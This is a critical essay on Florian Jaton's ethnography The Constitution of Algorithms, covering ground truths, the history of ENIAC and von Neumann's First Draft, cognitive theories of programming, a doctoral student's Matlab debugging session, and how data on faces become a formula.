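# Florian Jaton on programming and mathematical formulating in The Constitution of Algorithms

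## What did Jaton study, and why does he say the work behind algorithms is hidden?

Florian Jaton's *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) is an ethnography of a university laboratory that designs algorithms for processing digital images. An ethnographer joins a group for a long time and writes down what its members do. Sociologists began studying natural scientists this way in the 1970s, in work they call laboratory studies, but very few had studied computer scientists. *L'assemblée des algorithmes*, a review in French by Alexandre (2021), places the book at the intersection of ethnography, the history of computing and the philosophy of science. The book does alternate between chapters of observation and chapters of historical and philosophical argument.

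Jaton studies how people make algorithms, which are, loosely, computerized methods of calculation. Most sociologists who write about algorithms study their effects instead, such as those on labor markets or surveillance. Jaton sees an algorithm as the product of work that somebody can watch and describe, and he thinks the usual ways of talking about algorithms hide that work.

### The laboratory and the three activities

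The laboratory, which Jaton calls "the Lab", belonged to the computer science faculty of what he describes as a European technical institute, though his acknowledgments thank the Lab's director, Sabine Süsstrunk of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne. Between ten and sixteen people worked there, most of them doctoral students, and they worked mainly to publish papers in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Jaton arrived in November 2013 with no experience of computer science and stayed until March 2016. He was a full member, with a desk, an account on the servers, a place in a running project and the usual duty to present his work at the weekly meetings. He also took classes in signal processing and the programming language Python so that he could discuss what mattered to his colleagues. He left with about a thousand pages of handwritten notes, two thousand text files and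 hundreds of recordings. He also did twenty-five interviews, but found them less valuable than conversations over coffee and lunch.

Jaton wrote down courses of action, a term he takes from Jacques Theureau, who studied people at work in places such as nuclear control rooms. A course of action is a sequence of gestures, looks, speech and interactions with things that may end up producing something, such as a plank, a court decision or a program. In the Lab, the individual actions were small. People scribbled on scratch paper, compared graphs, typed, moved the mouse and went for coffee. By following these actions patiently, Jaton found that some of them added up to a database or an algorithm.

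Jaton groups courses of action that share an aim into "activities", and the book describes three. Ground-truthing is building the database that defines a problem and its right answers. Programming is writing numbered lists of instructions that make a computer process data in desired ways. Formulating is translating things until they have the same form as already defined mathematical objects. He does not think the list is complete, and he warns that the three activities overlapped in the Lab.

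All three produce inscriptions, which are durable, movable traces of events, such as error messages, tables, graphs and formulas. They are useful because they leave out most of the event. Jaton borrows the sociologist Dorothy Smith's example of a birth certificate, which records a name, a date, a place and the parents' names but omits everything the parents might want to remember. He accepts that his own book is selective in the same way, which is why its title includes "constitution", a word that can mean both how something comes to be and a document that argues for how things should be.

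A ground truth is a database that pairs inputs with the outputs people have decided are correct. The first part of the book uses saliency detection, the task of finding whatever in a picture first catches the eye, as its running example. For years nobody could test such algorithms properly on ordinary photographs, because viewers disagree about what stands out. Jaton recounts how Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2007 by narrowing the task to finding the single most salient object in a picture. They collected 130,099 photographs and kept the 20,840 that, in their own judgement, contained only one such object. Three people then drew a rectangle round the object in each picture. The team kept the roughly 13,000 pictures on which the rectangles agreed closely enough, using a threshold of 80 percent of pixels in common. Nine more people labeled 5,000 of those, and the average of their nine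 rectangles became the correct answer for each picture. The team developed its algorithm on 3,000 of the labeled pictures and tested it on 4,000 others.

If the ground truth contains 48 targets, and an algorithm finds 30 of them but also marks 12 things that are not targets, its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 30/42, or about 0.71. Its recall, the share of the targets it found, is 30/48, or 0.625. Both numbers depend on where people drew the rectangles. In 2008 Wang and Li pointed out that an algorithm that traced an object's true outline could score worse than a cruder one that filled the rectangle, and they relabeled three hundred pictures by contour. When Jaton joined a group of three researchers in November 2013, they wanted an algorithm that could handle faces and several objects in a cluttered picture. No existing ground truth had enough pictures of this kind, so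 the group decided to pay online workers to label a new one. Jaton concludes that, to a certain extent, "we get the algorithms of our ground truths."

### Papers, textbooks and the circus

Computer scientists publish a lot about their algorithms, but Jaton spent two and a half years in a laboratory because, he argues, their papers report results and leave out most of the activity that led to them. He relies here on the sociologist Michael Lynch, who observed that the methods section of a scientific paper is written for readers who are already competent, so it omits the unwritten skills needed to follow its instructions. Authors are also competing with rivals, so they remove doubts that would weaken their case. Manuals teach students how the work should be done, which, as Lucy Suchman argued, leaves out the contingencies of how it is actually done. Jaton still considers both kinds of source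 useful, but he objects to relying on them alone.

The saliency example suggests that papers contain rather more of the work than this implies, although Jaton does not remark on it. The photograph counts, the agreement threshold and the labeling procedure all come from Liu and colleagues' published article, so a critic could challenge their idea of saliency from the article alone. The article leaves out the hesitations, abandoned attempts and scratch notes. An ethnographer has to show case by case whether those matter for understanding the finished algorithm.

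Textbooks also give the word "algorithm" a fixed meaning. In Jaton's first week, a colleague suggested that the undergraduate course on algorithms might let him finish his research very quickly. The manuals he then consulted closely agree that an algorithm is a step-by-step method, precise enough for a computer, that solves a problem by turning inputs into outputs. Jaton quotes Skiena's 2008 manual, in which an algorithm takes any possible input and "transforms it to the desired output". Once the problem and solution are in place, the remaining job is to find the best method for getting from one to the other, and a good deal of elegant mathematics serves that purpose.

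Jaton accepts the mathematics but objects that the definition starts with a problem already set. Somebody had to decide what the problem was, and in the saliency case that decision also determined how the answers would be scored. Under the definition, writing the code is a mere means to an end, and the mathematical statements inside the algorithm appear, as he puts it, "out of the blue". This is a little unfair to the textbooks, since a definition doesn't have to explain how a thing is made. The objection is stronger when people take the definition as an account of where algorithms come from, and argue over a bad output as though only the steps of the procedure could be at fault.

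Jaton thinks the invisibility of work can be positive or negative, a distinction he takes from Star and Strauss and illustrates with a trapeze act. If the audience knew all about the rigging and the training, the act would lose some of its wonder, so the invisibility of this preparation is positive. It becomes negative when there is an accident and people dispute what went wrong, because they then need to know how the performers put the act together and which parts of it could change.

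On this view, the hidden work behind algorithms began to matter as public disputes about them multiplied. Jaton traces these disputes from late-1990s studies showing that search engines covered only a small part of the web, through arguments about surveillance and discrimination, to the weekly controversies of the 2010s. He hopes that descriptions of how people make algorithms will give the disputing parties something to negotiate over. Without them, he fears what Malte Ziewitz called an "algorithmic drama", in which critics who look only at effects argue in a circle: algorithms are powerful because nobody can inspect them, and nobody can inspect them because they are powerful. But the circus example supports a narrower conclusion than Jaton draws. After a fall, the investigators want to find the frayed rope. Similarly, a controversy shows that people need some account of the hidden work,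 but not necessarily an ethnographer's.

### From ENIAC to the *First Draft*

Jaton thinks programming has been surprisingly hard to describe given its importance, and he goes back to the Second World War to explain why. The US Army needed firing tables, booklets that gunners used to aim, and each new long-distance weapon required calculations for several thousand trajectories. In April 1943 the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia received a $400,000 contract for ENIAC, an electronic machine that would do these calculations. It would perform five thousand operations a second, compared with three for the electromechanical Harvard Mark I. Punched cards and paper tape could not feed it instructions at that speed, so the chief designers, John Mauchly and John Presper Eckert, had people set up each calculation by hand with wires, switches and dials.

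This was miserable work. The engineers turned an equation into a logical diagram, then an electronic diagram, then an enormous "panel diagram" on large sheets of paper. The operators, mainly women who had worked as human calculators, had to make sense of the panel diagram and turn it into settings. The diagrams and settings often contained errors, and people went back and forth between office and hangar to find them. Jaton argues that, for those involved, it hardly made sense to separate the computer from its instructions, because the whole arrangement of engineers, operators and equipment computed the equation.

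John von Neumann, a famous mathematician who needed large calculations for the atomic bomb project, saw it differently. He came across ENIAC in the summer of 1944 and then helped plan a successor, EDVAC, which would store both its data and its instructions electronically. In 1945 he summed up the discussions in the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, and thirty-one copies went to other wartime computing projects that June. The report described a machine made of "organs", with a memory, inputs and outputs, but left out the people who would have to make it work. Jaton puts this omission down largely to von Neumann's position as a visiting consultant. He draws on the literary scholar Katherine Hayles to compare von Neumann to a man who dictates a letter, catches a plane and finds the letter typed on his desk when he returns.

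According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the report inspired the designers of early computers at Manchester and Cambridge, as did a series of lectures in 1946 and later reports from von Neumann's own team. The report left out the labor of programming, which soon proved considerable. Maurice Wilkes, who led the Cambridge project, recalled realizing in 1949 that he would spend much of the rest of his life finding errors in his own programs. General Electric bought a UNIVAC, a commercial computer, in 1954, and Jaton says the company needed two years and a new programming team to get it to do basic accounting.

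Jaton takes much of his ENIAC material from a 2016 book by the historians of computing Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope, so their agreement with him on the facts is not independent support. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) make a different criticism in *Reconsidering the Stored Program Concept*. They argue that it is misleading to reduce a cluster of 1940s technologies to a single idea, the "stored program", and they propose three more precise notions to replace it. Jaton accepts this. According to an abstract in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a history of science congress, the *First Draft* does not contain the phrase "stored program", or even the word "program". The article in Communications of the ACM dates the term "stored-program computer" to the 1950s and says it later became an abstract concept. Later readers may therefore have introduced some of the abstraction that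 Jaton finds in von Neumann's 1945 text.

The record is mixed on Jaton's claim that von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* pushed programming out of sight. The report included a fairly complete set of instructions for the machine, and in 1947 von Neumann and Herman Goldstine wrote another report entirely about planning and coding problems. Jaton says in an endnote that they treated the planning as difficult and the coding that followed as mostly routine, which looks more like underrating programming than ignoring it. Von Neumann also saw more of the process than the picture of a man who saw only clean results suggests. According to the editor's introduction to the *First Draft*, he arranged for the bomb project to be ENIAC's first major user and served as a consultant for the next year and a half, so he had a practical stake in getting problems onto the machine, even if other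 people did the wiring.

Jaton also mentions the influence of wartime secrecy and of manufacturers, who found it easier to sell a device than an infrastructure with a large staff. His history shows convincingly that describing computers without the labor became standard, but it does not separate the effect of one report from these other influences. It also conflates two senses of "hidden", unknown and undescribed. By 1959 a single American contractor had more than seven hundred programmers working on an air defense system, so employers knew that programming was work, but they lacked a description of what the work consisted of.

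### Measuring programmers

That same air defense project prompted the first large attempt to find out who could program. In 1956 the RAND Corporation needed many programmers quickly, so its psychologists designed aptitude tests to select them. IBM introduced its own test in 1959, and by one estimate that Jaton cites, 80 percent of businesses hiring programmers in 1962 used some such test. One question on the IBM test described a sorting machine that handles 1,000 cards a minute, less 20 percent for handling time. Candidates had to work out how long it would take to put 5,000 cards through five times and 9,000 cards through seven times. (The answer is an hour and fifty minutes.) Jaton makes the good point that the test had candidates do what a computer would do, when the job was to get a computer to do it. He grants that the tests had one welcome effect, which was that women without degrees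 could pass them and be taken seriously as programmers.

In the 1970s, psychologists turned to experiments. They gave programming tasks to groups that differed in, for example, experience or access to flowcharts, and compared the scores. The results often confirmed what software contractors already knew, such as that experienced programmers do better than inexperienced ones. Jaton complains that the experimenters recorded the conditions and the outcome but skipped what came between. That can be sensible when studying traffic flow or migration, but a programming session involves one, two or perhaps three people, who work slowly enough for an observer to follow.

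Cognitive psychologists made a similar complaint from the late 1970s on. Scores varied widely among people in the same group, so they proposed to study the "mental models" behind programmers' good and bad performance. They too set test problems, but they also collected comments, keystroke counts and timings, which they compared with the best answers and with a general theory of thinking. These studies came closer to the work of programming than Jaton's summary verdict suggests. But they still relied on set tasks, and the researchers looked for whatever would fit a model and paid little attention to the role of colleagues.

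### Is the cognitive explanation circular?

Jaton's main objection to the cognitive studies is that their reasoning is circular. On his account, cognitive psychology treats the mind as something like a computer, which turns perceptions into behavior by running mental programs on them. This is the computer described in the *First Draft*, a description that assumes somebody has already written the programs. So a psychologist who explains how people write programs by appealing to their mental programs is explaining programs by programs, which Jaton calls "a perfect tautology".

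Jaton backs this up with history. He thinks ideas about the mind were mostly borrowed from the computer, though people often say that engineers modeled the computer on the mind. When Alan Turing described his abstract computing machine in 1937, he was thinking of a person calculating with paper, notes and rules, not of a brain alone. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts simplified neurons into units that either fire or do not, and presented the brain as a network of logical operators. Von Neumann used these simplified neurons to describe EDVAC, and psychologists later treated his description as a truth about minds.

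Even if all of that is right, the charge of circularity does not follow. Suppose a student has to write a program that averages a list of numbers. A psychologist proposes that she splits the goal into parts (add the numbers, count them, divide), remembers a way of doing each part, writes it down and checks the result. This procedure could be called a mental program, but it does not contain the averaging program, and she could use the same procedure to write a program that sorts a list of names. The proposal may be false or too vague to be worth much, but it is not circular, because a general procedure for planning code is different from the code it produces, even if both are called programs.

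Jaton also makes the stronger claim that, on the computational view, the brain picks the right mental program from an "infinite library of all possible programs", so nobody can ask how any one of them came about. That would follow if the brain contained every program in advance, but being able to run any program is not the same as already having it. Jaton draws much the same distinction against von Neumann when he says that defining a universal machine is very different from getting one to do something in particular. A cognitive psychologist can fairly use that distinction in reply to Jaton.

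The planning procedure must also come from somewhere, and its source can't always be another procedure. Learning is the obvious candidate, and some of the studies Jaton cites were about how people acquire programming skill. His empirical complaint is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the charge of tautology. He objects that decades of tests and models revealed little about what programmers do all day, and one researcher in the field admitted that the mental models did not much improve anyone's programming. Jaton was not the first to look at this daily work, and he names a 1995 observational study of programmers by Button and Sharrock among the rare exceptions.

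Jaton replaces the computational view with what philosophers call enactive cognition. Enactivists reject what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the "classical sandwich", the idea that perception brings in information, thinking works on it, and action follows, each as a separate stage. They see thinking as a skilled engagement with one's surroundings, in which a person notices what the situation lets her do, does it, and so changes what there is to notice next. Thinking depends on the kind of body she has and on what she cares about, and it can include tools. On this view, when a programmer changes a line, runs the program and looks at the result, the changing and the looking are part of her thinking rather than the carrying out of a thought she had already finished.

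Jaton is more confident in this view than his evidence warrants. He points to artificial intelligence programs of the 1950s to 1980s that could play chess but had great trouble finding their way out of a room, while simple electromechanical "turtles" moved around without any internal symbols. That is evidence against only one generation of programs, and it concerns movement, whereas the case for mental representations is probably strongest for tasks full of symbols, such as writing code. He also says that enactivism makes the "frame problem" disappear. This is the problem of how a mind picks out what is relevant from everything that reaches it, as a cricket batter picks out the ball. Enactivists treat this selection as part of cognition from the start, but that doesn't explain how the batter does it.

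Jaton can watch people program without winning this argument. He needs only the premise that some of the work happens between the person, the keyboard and the screen, which even a psychologist who believes in mental representations can accept.

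## How does a programmer get from a problem to working code?

In his own description of programming, Jaton follows a doctoral student, whom he calls DF, as DF writes a program about twenty lines long. Programming was hard to observe in the Lab because the code was cryptic to a newcomer and changed constantly, and the programmers were concentrating too hard to answer questions.

Jaton got round this by starting a small image-processing project of his own. The Lab's members helped him design it and agreed to a "helping clause", which let him ask for help whenever he got stuck. He needed eight sessions. Because his helpers were working on his computer and his problem, he could record the screen and the conversation, take notes and ask questions without delaying anyone's research. DF's program, which Jaton calls PROG, comes from the fifth session.

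### The plan for PROG

Jaton had 254 online workers each look at fifty photographs from a set of five hundred. They drew one or more rectangles around whatever first caught their attention, and graded each picture from one to seven for how hard the choice was. On a picture of a bird, the rectangles nearly coincided and the average grade was 1.16. On another picture they lay almost anywhere, and the average was 5.25. Jaton wanted a program that could tell these two kinds of picture apart. Splitting a picture into parts (the bird and the rest) makes sense for the first kind and could help compress the image, but it probably doesn't make sense for the second.

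Jaton had the rectangles but no measure of how well they agreed. The Lab's director told him to go through each pixel and count how many rectangles contained it. Jaton understood the idea but couldn't write it in Matlab, a programming language and software package suited to matrices (grids of numbers). He emailed DF, who replied that it should be quite easy.

DF sketched the steps in Jaton's notebook before typing anything. The program would start with a grid of zeros the size of the picture. It would add one to every pixel inside the first rectangle, then one to every pixel inside the second, and so on until it ran out of rectangles. Suppose a picture is five pixels wide and three high. One rectangle covers the first three columns of the top two rows, and another covers the last three columns of the bottom two rows. PROG should produce this:

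```
1 1 1 0 0
1 1 2 1 1
0 0 1 1 1
```

The 2 marks the only pixel inside both rectangles. Ten pixels are in just one rectangle, and four are in neither. Jaton needed these three totals for his graphs.

Jaton calls a plan of this kind a scenario. He starts from Lucy Suchman's example of a canoeist who sits above the falls and plans a route through the rapids. The plan puts her in a good position, but once she is in the water she relies on her skill. DF's sketch similarly leaves out how to define a rectangle in Matlab. Jaton adds that a scenario commits the person who tells it to carrying it out. Unlike a parent whose bedtime story is over when the child falls asleep, DF still had to make the program do what he had said it would. He could also revise the scenario on the way, as a film director can revise a script.

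### Finding the faulty line

DF's first version had sixteen lines. In simplified form, its main part looked like this:

```
for each worker i:
    j = 0
    repeat:
        rect = users{i, j+3}
        if rect is empty, stop
        j = j + 1
        add 1 to every pixel inside rect
```

Here `users` is a table with one row per worker. The rectangles start in the third column, so `j+3` selects the first rectangle when `j` is 0 and the second when `j` is 1.

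Jaton numbers the changes on the screen from T0. When DF ran the program, the message "Index exceeds matrix dimensions" appeared in red. It came from the interpreter, the software that translates the code for the machine and stops at a line it can't translate. PROG had referred to a position outside some grid, but the message did not identify the grid or the line.

DF first printed the size of the picture and got 1024, 712 and 3. Jaton confirmed that 1024 × 712 was right for this picture, so the program had loaded the correct one. The 3 refers to the red, green and blue layers of a color image, and DF suspected that it was causing the trouble. He changed the program to use only the first two numbers, and the same error came back. (He kept the change, sensibly, since a count needs only one layer.)

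Next, DF wondered whether the first rectangle stuck out of the picture. He printed its four numbers, 197, 91, 323 and 371, which are its horizontal start, vertical start, width and height. Jaton works out that 197 + 323 is 520, which is less than 1024, and 91 + 371 is 462, which is less than 712, so the rectangle fits. Matlab lists a grid's height before its width, so DF should probably have compared 520 with 712 and 462 with 1024, but the rectangle fits that way too.

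DF then displayed the part of the picture inside the rectangle, and Jaton recognized it as the right part. DF checked one instruction against Matlab's help page and found no mistake. Another test filled the screen with zeros, which confused him. He rewrote the addition in a clumsier form that he was sure would work, but that made no difference.

At T8 he tried something he called "very, very stupid". He had the program print a 1 just before the line that fetches a rectangle and a 2 just after it. The screen showed 1, then the rectangle, then 2, then 1 again, then the error. In less than five minutes, he had found that the program got through that line once and failed on it the second time.

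Jaton calls this work aligning inscriptions. DF kept producing small traces of what the program was doing and comparing them with one another, with the code and with what Jaton remembered, until they pointed to a place in the script. Jaton insists that the last trace could not have done this alone, and that all the earlier ones led up to it. This accurately describes how DF found the line, since each failed guess left him fewer places to look. But the two markers and the error message are enough evidence to identify the line without the earlier checks, and he could have started with them.

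### How much this resembles laboratory science

Jaton compares DF's search with the way scientists learn about things they can't reach, such as a planet or a virus. They rely on a series of linked traces, which the sociologist of science Bruno Latour calls a "chain of reference". DF was trying to reach the interpreter, which works too fast for anyone to watch and whose inner workings were obscure even to DF. Jaton calls the interpreter a being with its own trajectory, "just as a cat or an elephant seal".

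Jaton points out that scientists and programmers also both tend to forget their instruments once they have the result. DF deleted his markers as soon as he no longer needed them. Somebody who studied only the finished script would never know they had existed, and Jaton thinks this is why research based on finished programs misses so much.

Jaton also admits that DF's search differs from a laboratory experiment. An experiment generally leads to a new object, whose properties scientists describe in papers and defend against rivals. DF's search led to a line in a script, and he didn't have to persuade anyone, only to make PROG follow the scenario.

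Jaton says only that programming sometimes resembles science. An electrician who tests a circuit section by section also takes readings of something she can't see.

Jaton notes that the 2017 version of Matlab would have given DF the line number. But a line number doesn't always lead straight to the mistake. In *Éléments pour une sociologie de l'activité de programmation*, Jaton (2022) describes another session from the same project, in which a doctoral student called GY was writing a program to sort the workers' text files. The error message named a line, but she checked it against the help page and found it correct. After several more checks, she printed a rectangle's coordinates and got 1058 instead of four separate numbers. The mistake was four lines above the one named in the message, where the program picked every second character from a line of text instead of every second item from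 a list.

In a company, the next person to hunt for an error is often someone who didn't write the code. Jaton draws here on *The mundane work of writing and reading computer programs* (Button and Sharrock, 1995), which by his account showed how programmers choose names, lay out code and add comments so that others can read it. He suggests that these features work as landmarks in later searches for errors. This link between the two studies is plausible, but it can't be tested with PROG, because DF wrote PROG for Jaton's use alone. *Reading as Part of Computer Programming* (Rooksby, Martin and Rouncefield, 2006) observed programmers reading code in pairs and alone, and explained both in terms of shared social practices. That suggests DF's reading habits were partly social too, even when he stared silently at the screen.

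### From the faulty line to a picture

DF then deleted his markers (T9) and added a condition to stop the loop if `j+3` was larger than a certain size. His first version, at T10, used `j` to look up that size. But `j` was still 0, and Matlab counts from 1, so he got a new error. At T11 he compared `j+3` with `size(users,2)` instead, and the red message disappeared.

The program had run, but nothing on the screen showed whether it had counted anything. "OK, it may work," DF said. At T12 he had Matlab display the grid as an image, and a white shape appeared on a black background. Jaton thought this was close, but DF explained that the display showed every value above 1 as 1, so a pixel in six rectangles looked the same as a pixel in one.

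At T13 DF divided the grid by its largest value before displaying it. In the small example above, the largest value is 2, so the ones become 0.5 and appear gray, while the 2 becomes 1 and appears white. The division changes only the display, not the counts. DF said "This is it" when he saw shades of gray where he had seen plain white.

Jaton calls these moves technical detours. On his account, DF had stopped trying to learn about the obstacles and was bringing in new things to get around them. Jaton draws each step with a notation that Latour and two colleagues proposed in the 1990s, though he admits it was never widely adopted. Each row of the diagram is a moment in the project. The "allies" that help the project along are on the left and the "opponents" that block it are on the right, and either can be a line of code, a message or something DF said. There are four opponents at T8, T9 and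 T10, two at T11, three at T12 and none at T13. The diagrams show that fixing one problem exposed another, which isn't visible in the finished script.

But they make searching and repairing look more separate than they were. Displaying the grid at T12 was a way of finding out what the program had done, much like displaying the rectangle at T5. Jaton does say that the two kinds of practice overlap in the middle of the action.

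The scenario matters most in these last steps. The Matlab interpreter reported no error at T11 or T12, but DF continued because he knew what the grid was for. Jaton also connects the scenario with the pleasure of programming. DF told him he loved the work because "you should never lose the thread", and Jaton suggests the enjoyment comes from constantly checking what is done against what remains, until for a moment nothing is left to do. Jaton thinks this might help explain why people write free software without pay. He calls the idea adventurous, which is fair because it rests largely on one short exchange.

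### Was the second rectangle too big?

The printed code does not support Jaton's explanation of the error. At T8, DF said that `j+3` became too big after the first rectangle and added that "if the second rectangle is bigger, it just can't increment". Jaton takes the second remark literally. He lists the oversized second rectangle among the opponents and writes that DF knew for a fact that it was blocking the interpreter. He repeats DF's remark without correction in the 2022 article.

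But the repair checks the table of workers, not the size of any rectangle. `size(users,2)` is the number of columns in that table, and the new condition tests whether the program is about to read past the last one. The original loop was supposed to stop when it fetched an empty cell. If a worker's rectangles filled the row, there was no empty cell, and the program tried to read past the end of the table. The markers fit this explanation, because the program failed while fetching the second rectangle, before it could have added anything to the grid. The table for this picture seems to have had only three columns, which would mean that nobody had drawn a second rectangle.

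This reading relies on the code as printed in the book, which can't be exactly what DF ran because it has at least one misplaced bracket. Still, the repair makes good sense on this reading and very little on Jaton's. DF may well have understood the fault and described it loosely to a beginner.

The account of how DF found the line survives the mistake, because it depends on what he printed and compared. The mistake affects the diagrams more, since they include an opponent that probably never existed. It also weakens Jaton's advice that readers need not understand all the code and should watch the changes between steps. The changes show that DF added a condition, but readers have to understand the condition to know what he had found out.

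Jaton's statement that no uncertainty remained at T13 also needs qualifying. DF had good reason to be satisfied, but that did not prove the program correct. The script handled only the first picture, and DF still had to adapt it to the other 499. If that picture had only one rectangle, the run did not test how the script handles a second. The script may also cover one column too many, since columns 197 to 520 inclusive make 324 columns and the rectangle is recorded as 323 wide. Nobody would notice the extra column in a gray image.

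### Does a programmer solve problems?

Jaton concludes that programmers "may never solve any problem". When a program fails, he argues, they first build up traces that point to a location. Finding it prompts them to bring in something new to get around the obstacle. "Nothing is solved; something is located", he writes, and the detour that follows is soon forgotten. He thinks the terms "problem solving" and even "debugging" treat the locating and the detour as one activity, and so miss the rhythm of what programmers do.

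The distinction is useful, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because describing the steps of solving a problem in more detail doesn't show that no problem was solved. A plumber who finds a leak and then replaces the pipe has done two different things, and together they solve the problem.

The two main repairs in PROG also differ in a way that Jaton's argument overlooks. DF worked around Matlab's display rule when he divided by the maximum, because he changed the numbers he gave Matlab and left the rule alone. The new stopping condition, however, corrected a fault in his own loop. It is hard to see what more he could have done to solve that problem than find the missing condition and add it. Jaton's scenario even provides a standard for success, because it defines what the program should do.

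PROG does support his complaint about the psychologists' experiments, since a score would not show the false lead about color layers, the markers or the image that was nearly right. In *Software actually*, a later commentary on Paula Bialski's ethnography of a Berlin navigation-software company, Jaton calls software development "a problem-oriented process" in which errors organize much of the work. PROG supports that claim much better than it supports the idea that nobody solves anything.

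### One session in a project made for the purpose

Jaton argues that a sample can be representative only of a population with clear boundaries, like the inhabitants of a town or the words in a book. Nobody has drawn such boundaries around programming, because hardly anybody has observed programmers at work. This is his reply to the objection that a few minutes of work on a tiny program, in a project designed for the study, can't represent programming in general. He imagines a street artist in Leipzig animating her website, a Boeing engineer updating the software for cabin pressure and a computer scientist sorting text files. These cases differ in many ways, but Jaton says "we still have to start somewhere" because ethnographers have described almost none of this work.

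This is a good answer to somebody who demands a statistical sample. One case can show that a practice exists and what it looks like, but not how common or important it is. Jaton goes beyond what one case can show when he says he believes aligning inscriptions is central to programming.

The helping session may also have shaped what Jaton saw. DF was working on Jaton's data with Jaton sitting next to him, and he twice used Jaton's answers to rule out a cause. He also said he was "a bit rusty", and GY, in the other session, had trouble remembering how Matlab worked. People who are out of practice probably look more things up and try more small experiments. GY's session shows the same pattern as DF's, but it comes from the same project, so it does little to answer the objection.

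According to Jaton, Bialski's developers spent most of their time maintaining and adapting old software that many other people had written. He praises her book but complains that it contains almost no account of anybody writing code, and that the little it does contain comes from interviews. DF's session provides that kind of detail, but for a new program that one person wrote and only Jaton needed to use.

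## How do data in a laboratory become a mathematical formula?

DF's program only had to count rectangles, so it needed no mathematics beyond addition. Papers on image processing usually also contain formulas, and Jaton follows the development of one that estimates how important a face is in a photograph, from a table of labels to an equation in a manuscript. He first devotes a chapter to mathematics itself, because he thinks nobody can describe how formulas get into a laboratory while treating mathematics as the expression of some higher reality.

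### How a mathematical claim becomes a fact

Jaton starts from the simple observation that mathematicians write claims, some of which convince more people than others. He thinks a claim has to survive four "trials" to become a fact. Editors and referees have to accept it, its references have to support it, its argument has to leave a skeptical reader no way to avoid the conclusion, and later authors have to use it.

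In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring countries match. He had the reader cover a country with a paper patch, repeat this until one country was left, and then peel the patches off in reverse order. Mathematicians believed the proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood drew a map on which one of Kempe's steps failed because two color swaps that worked separately did not work together. Kempe accepted the refutation.

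Claims that survive lose the traces of how they were made. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication contained several demonstrations, but later authors kept only the results, combined them with earlier work by Ralph Hartley and condensed them into a short formula. By 2013 a lecturer could show that formula on a slide to three hundred engineering students, who would have to know it for the exam. Jaton thinks the same thing happened to logic. He relies on the historian Reviel Netz, who traced deduction to Greek geometers comparing lettered parts of diagrams. Jaton points out that nobody now cites Aristotle when drawing a valid inference.

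Jaton concludes that "no superior necessity" helps mathematical claims become facts. Kempe's case is hard to reconcile with this. He and Heawood published in comparable journals, and Heawood cited only Kempe's paper, but Heawood had a map that anybody could check. We can call this persuasion, as Jaton does, but it would not have worked if Kempe's method had been able to color the map. So although we can use the four trials to trace when mathematicians changed their minds, we need the map to understand why.

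### Pencils, rats and plastic sheets

According to Jaton, mathematicians also run experiments, in what he calls "flat" laboratories. He compares William Rowan Hamilton, working with pencil and paper in Dublin in 1843, with Roger Guillemin, whose California laboratory was testing a newly purified peptide on rat cells in 1972. Guillemin expected the peptide to trigger growth hormone. The graphs showed the hormone falling, and did so again when his staff repeated the experiment, so he dropped the idea and named the substance somatostatin.

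Hamilton was trying to extend complex numbers, which can be drawn as line segments on a plane, to three dimensions. He wanted the algebra and the geometry to agree when he multiplied two segments, so that the length of the product would equal the product of the lengths. For example, the segments (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1) have squared lengths of 14 and 6, so the squared length of their product should be 84. Multiplying them by Hamilton's rules, and leaving out the product of the two imaginary units, gives −3, 5 and 7, whose squares add up to 83. The missing 1 comes from a term that Hamilton could not get rid of, however often he repeated the calculation. He finally accounted for it by adding a fourth dimension, and called the new objects quaternions.

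Jaton then asks how mathematics comes into contact with something like a rat's brain. His best example is from Michael Lynch's study of a brain research laboratory in the 1970s. The researchers wanted to know whether nerve fibers grow into a damaged area next to them. They damaged the brains of many nearly identical rats in the same way and killed the rats at different intervals. They sliced a region where the fibers form a regular grid, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and pinned the photographs to cardboard in chronological order. Then they laid a clear plastic sheet over the photographs and drew a scale on it. They used the scale to measure distances and found that the surviving fibers had moved into the lower 25 percent of the area that the damaged ones had occupied.

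"Mathematics does not apply to the world," Jaton writes. People have to translate things into mathematical form step by step, which he calls formulating. The brain loses most of its properties in this translation, but the researchers get something they can handle, send to colleagues, compare with other results, examine with more mathematics and print in a paper.

### Collecting faces for a formula that did not exist yet

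Jaton's case comes from the saliency project he joined. Its members, doctoral students BJ and GY and postdoctoral researcher CL, wanted their algorithm to grade the faces and objects in a picture by importance. Jaton follows only the part about faces.

At the first meeting, CL said that one large face counts for more than many small ones, and GY added that each face "loses" some saliency when there are many. These ideas came from published experiments on gaze, psychology and neurobiology, and they affected the ground truth from the start. After Jaton had put nine hundred photographs on the server, BJ ran his own face detector over them, plotted the sizes and numbers of faces, and asked for about two hundred more pictures with two or more large faces. BJ explained that without a wider range of cases, they would have trouble fitting the data later.

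Online workers then drew rectangles around whatever stood out to them. The importance of a face, written ψ (psi), is the number of workers who drew a rectangle specifically around that face, divided by the number who labeled the picture. Fourteen workers labeled the first picture. Thirteen marked a woman's face, twelve marked a face in the middle and ten marked one on the right, so the values of ψ are 0.928, 0.857 and 0.714.

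By March 2014 the ground truth was ready. The group set aside six hundred pictures for testing and kept two hundred, 152 of which contained faces, for designing the algorithm. They then needed a way to calculate ψ from a picture that no worker had labeled.

### From the table to the equation

Jaton counts five translations. The data began as a spreadsheet with the name of each picture, four coordinates for each labeled face and the values of ψ. It was hard to see any relationship in it.

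The group first used new code and BJ's detector to replace the coordinates with two numbers: *s*, the share of the picture that the face covers, and *n*, the number of faces in the picture. The woman's face, 159 pixels wide and 164 high, covers 6.5 percent of the picture, so *s* is 0.065. This step discarded the face's position, appearance and direction, which the group accepted because the published experiments had singled out size and number.

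The list also left out every face that no worker had marked, an omission Jaton doesn't discuss. The detector still counted these faces, so they raised *n* for their neighbors, but their own ψ values of zero were missing from the data. In a picture of a crowd, this could remove most of the faces, so the data probably made small faces in crowds look more important than they were.

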